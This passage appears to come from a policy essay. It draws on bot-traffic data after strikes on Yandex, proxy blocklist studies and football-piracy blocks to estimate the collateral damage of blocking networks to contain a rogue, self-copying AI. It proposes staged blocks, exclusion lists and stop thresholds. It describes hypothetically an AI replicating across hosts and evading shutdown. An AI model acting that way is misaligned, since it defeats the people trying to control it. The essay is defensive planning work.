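On 11 October, bot traffic from Yandex's main network almost disappeared from Cloudflare's public charts. InternetUA's *Після ударів по дата-центрах Яндекса різко впав бот-трафік* (2026) reported the next day that this had sharply reduced the activity of Russian bots spreading disinformation in Europe. The charts may have seemed to support this claim strongly, because they showed that bots had been making 99.6% of the requests from that network. One social media user treated a 56% fall in activity around a German far-right party as proof of Russian interference.

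But search engines also use bots to index websites. The same day, Radauskas (2026) explained in *Yandex bot traffic drop isn’t a Russian bot farm collapse* that the drop came from stalled indexing and didn't prove that any disinformation operation had gone offline. Two days later, Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026) confirmed that search indexing had stopped, while malicious bots had moved to other networks.

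Traffic from Yandex's search and cloud networks was still only 10–15% of normal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches*. The cloud network was sending fewer scans for security flaws, but heavy malicious traffic had moved to other hosting companies, including Radist and Selectel. 24 Канал's *На людей плевать* (2026) adds that traffic to social media from Russian addresses fell by just 0.6%, and bot activity on one platform by 5.7%. Cloudflare warned that it sees only traffic that reaches its own systems, so these figures may not hold elsewhere.

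Russia's bots would probably have recovered before services for ordinary people whatever anyone's priorities were, because moving a program to another company's servers is much easier than repairing a bombed data centre. The order of recovery therefore doesn't establish 24 Канал's conclusion that Russia put restoring its bots first.

The legitimate services stayed down while much of the malicious traffic continued, which is worrying for a government considering a block. If the government then blocked the new hosts as well, their other customers would also go offline. Unless it lifted the old blocks, the damage would keep growing even if the target stayed the same size.

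The Snowflake data give an idea of how fast a blocklist can grow. Chen and colleagues saw an average of 2,121 proxy addresses a day before demand surged in mid-June, but the total for the whole study was ten times that. A government that added every new address and never removed one would end up with a list of mostly addresses that proxies no longer used. Never updating the list doesn't work either, because a list frozen on one day covered 79% of the proxies seen the next day and about 65% two weeks later.

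A forecast based on the first day's list could therefore cover only a tenth of the addresses eventually blocked. A better forecast would include the list's expected growth and a date when each block expires unless someone renews it.

### Blocking in stages

A government can reduce the damage by starting with the cheapest blocks. In the example of the 1,000 addresses, suppose there is one copy of the AI at each:

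| Stage | Copies blocked | Sites lost | Sites lost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single-site addresses | 900 | 900 | 1 |
| 2. Addresses with 200 sites | 90 | 18,000 | 200 |
| 3. Addresses with 40,000 sites | 10 | 400,000 | 40,000 |

The first two stages reach 99% of the copies for less than 5% of the damage. Before starting the third, the government could ask the hosting companies to shut down the ten remaining machines, which might not affect any other customer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes disconnecting an AI or shutting down its hardware as a practical safeguard when the AI runs on known infrastructure. Disconnection or shutdown becomes harder when the activity crosses several organisations or supports essential services.

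Leaving out the ten addresses amounts to using an exclusion list. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about censors, who would do best to know in advance which networks would cause the most collateral damage if blocked. A useful list would also protect emergency services, hospitals, payment systems and the monitors that measure the damage, even if they use few domain names. Somebody would have to keep the addresses of these services up to date.

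Compiling the exclusion list automatically from a popularity ranking would be a mistake. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that two domains controlling Aisuru, a network of hundreds of thousands of hacked devices, had reached first and third place in a Cloudflare ranking. A list compiled this way would have exempted both from blocking. Hacked devices could similarly distort a forecast that uses popularity to estimate how many people visit each site.

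Each stage also needs a stop threshold, a level of damage above which the next stage doesn't go ahead. Some thresholds should be set for specific harms, such as any confirmed failure of emergency calls. Another should apply when the damage is well above the forecast. If the forecast for the first two stages was 18,900 sites and the monitors find 60,000, something was missing from the forecast, and the third stage could exceed its own forecast by far more. Evidence that the copies are simply moving elsewhere, as the bots did in October, would also be a good reason to stop.

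*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for comprehensive emergency protocols. Such a protocol should include the level of damage at which a block would be stopped, because officials will be tempted to raise that threshold during a crisis. Gruetzemacher cites the rules that halt stock trading during a rapid fall as a model for shutting down malfunctioning AI systems, and similar rules could automatically halt a block that was doing too much damage.

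This conflicts with Gruetzemacher's advice on hostile AI, which is to keep every measure in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. Lifting a block too soon could let the AI recover to its original strength. The two can be partly reconciled if crossing a threshold stops the block from expanding but doesn't lift it. Officials could then reconnect hospitals and other essential services one by one. The protocol should also specify what happens if the monitors stop reporting. Pausing the expansion would be safer for the public, unless the AI is causing so much harm that waiting is worse.

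### Testing a forecast on past blocks

Developers of a forecasting method could test it on past blocks before relying on it. They would take DNS records from the day before a block, calculate how many sites should fail, and compare the result with the number researchers later measured. The records must predate the block because later ones could contain information that nobody had at the time.

Spain would be a good place to start testing the method, because providers there have repeatedly imposed similar blocks. Italy's accidental block of a Cloudflare address in 2024 would test whether the method can recognise a single address shared by very many sites. Cloudflare's 2025 outage could test forecasts of lost sales, if shops were willing to share their figures.

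A handful of tests can't rule out an error much larger than any seen so far. Suppose the method has been tested on five past blocks and its worst forecast was too low by a factor of three. If the next block is drawn from the same kind of cases, the chance that its forecast will be too low by an even larger factor is 1 in 6. In general, the chance after n tests is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so getting it down to 5% takes 19 tests. Spain's many match days don't count as separate tests, because they mostly affected the same sites.

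A block against a rogue AI could also cover different networks from the football blocks, last longer and happen during an attack. Good results on football blocks would show that the method can count websites, but they would be much weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of blocking a cloud company for a week.

### Where the comparison with censorship fails

A censor or a football league can be satisfied with a block that stops most of its target, such as 99% of pirate streams. That may not be enough against a program that copies itself. If 10 of 1,000 copies survive and their number doubles every day, there are more than 1,000 again within a week. The first two stages in the example might therefore only delay the program's spread, and officials could come under pressure to block the last ten addresses despite the 400,000 sites that would be affected. Censorship data can show how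 much collateral damage blocking those addresses would cause, but not whether blocking them is necessary.

The blocks in Russia and Spain hit companies that hadn't removed the target themselves, but most cloud companies would presumably want a rogue AI off their machines as much as the government did. If they could find it, there might be no need to block their networks. Past censorship may therefore overstate the damage for AI running in well-managed data centres, while the Snowflake study understates it for AI on home computers.

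Censorship usually stops people in one country from reaching a service, and can succeed even if the service keeps running elsewhere. But copies of a rogue AI could keep working in any country that didn't join the block. Gruetzemacher says that no single country could effectively manage a major incident of this kind without international cooperation or violating other countries' sovereignty. A forecast for one country would leave out most of the people affected by an international block, so researchers would have to repeat the lookups in many countries.

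The damage from doing nothing also matters more than it does with piracy. If providers don't block a pirate stream, unrelated websites keep working, so every failure the block causes is an extra loss. But a rogue AI might take some of the same services offline that a block would. Suppose a block would disconnect 100 hospitals for a day, but without it the AI would probably disconnect 60 of them for a week. The block causes 100 hospital-days of disconnection and prevents 420. The first number could come from the hospitals' network records, but the second depends on what the AI would have done, which can't be estimated from past blocks.
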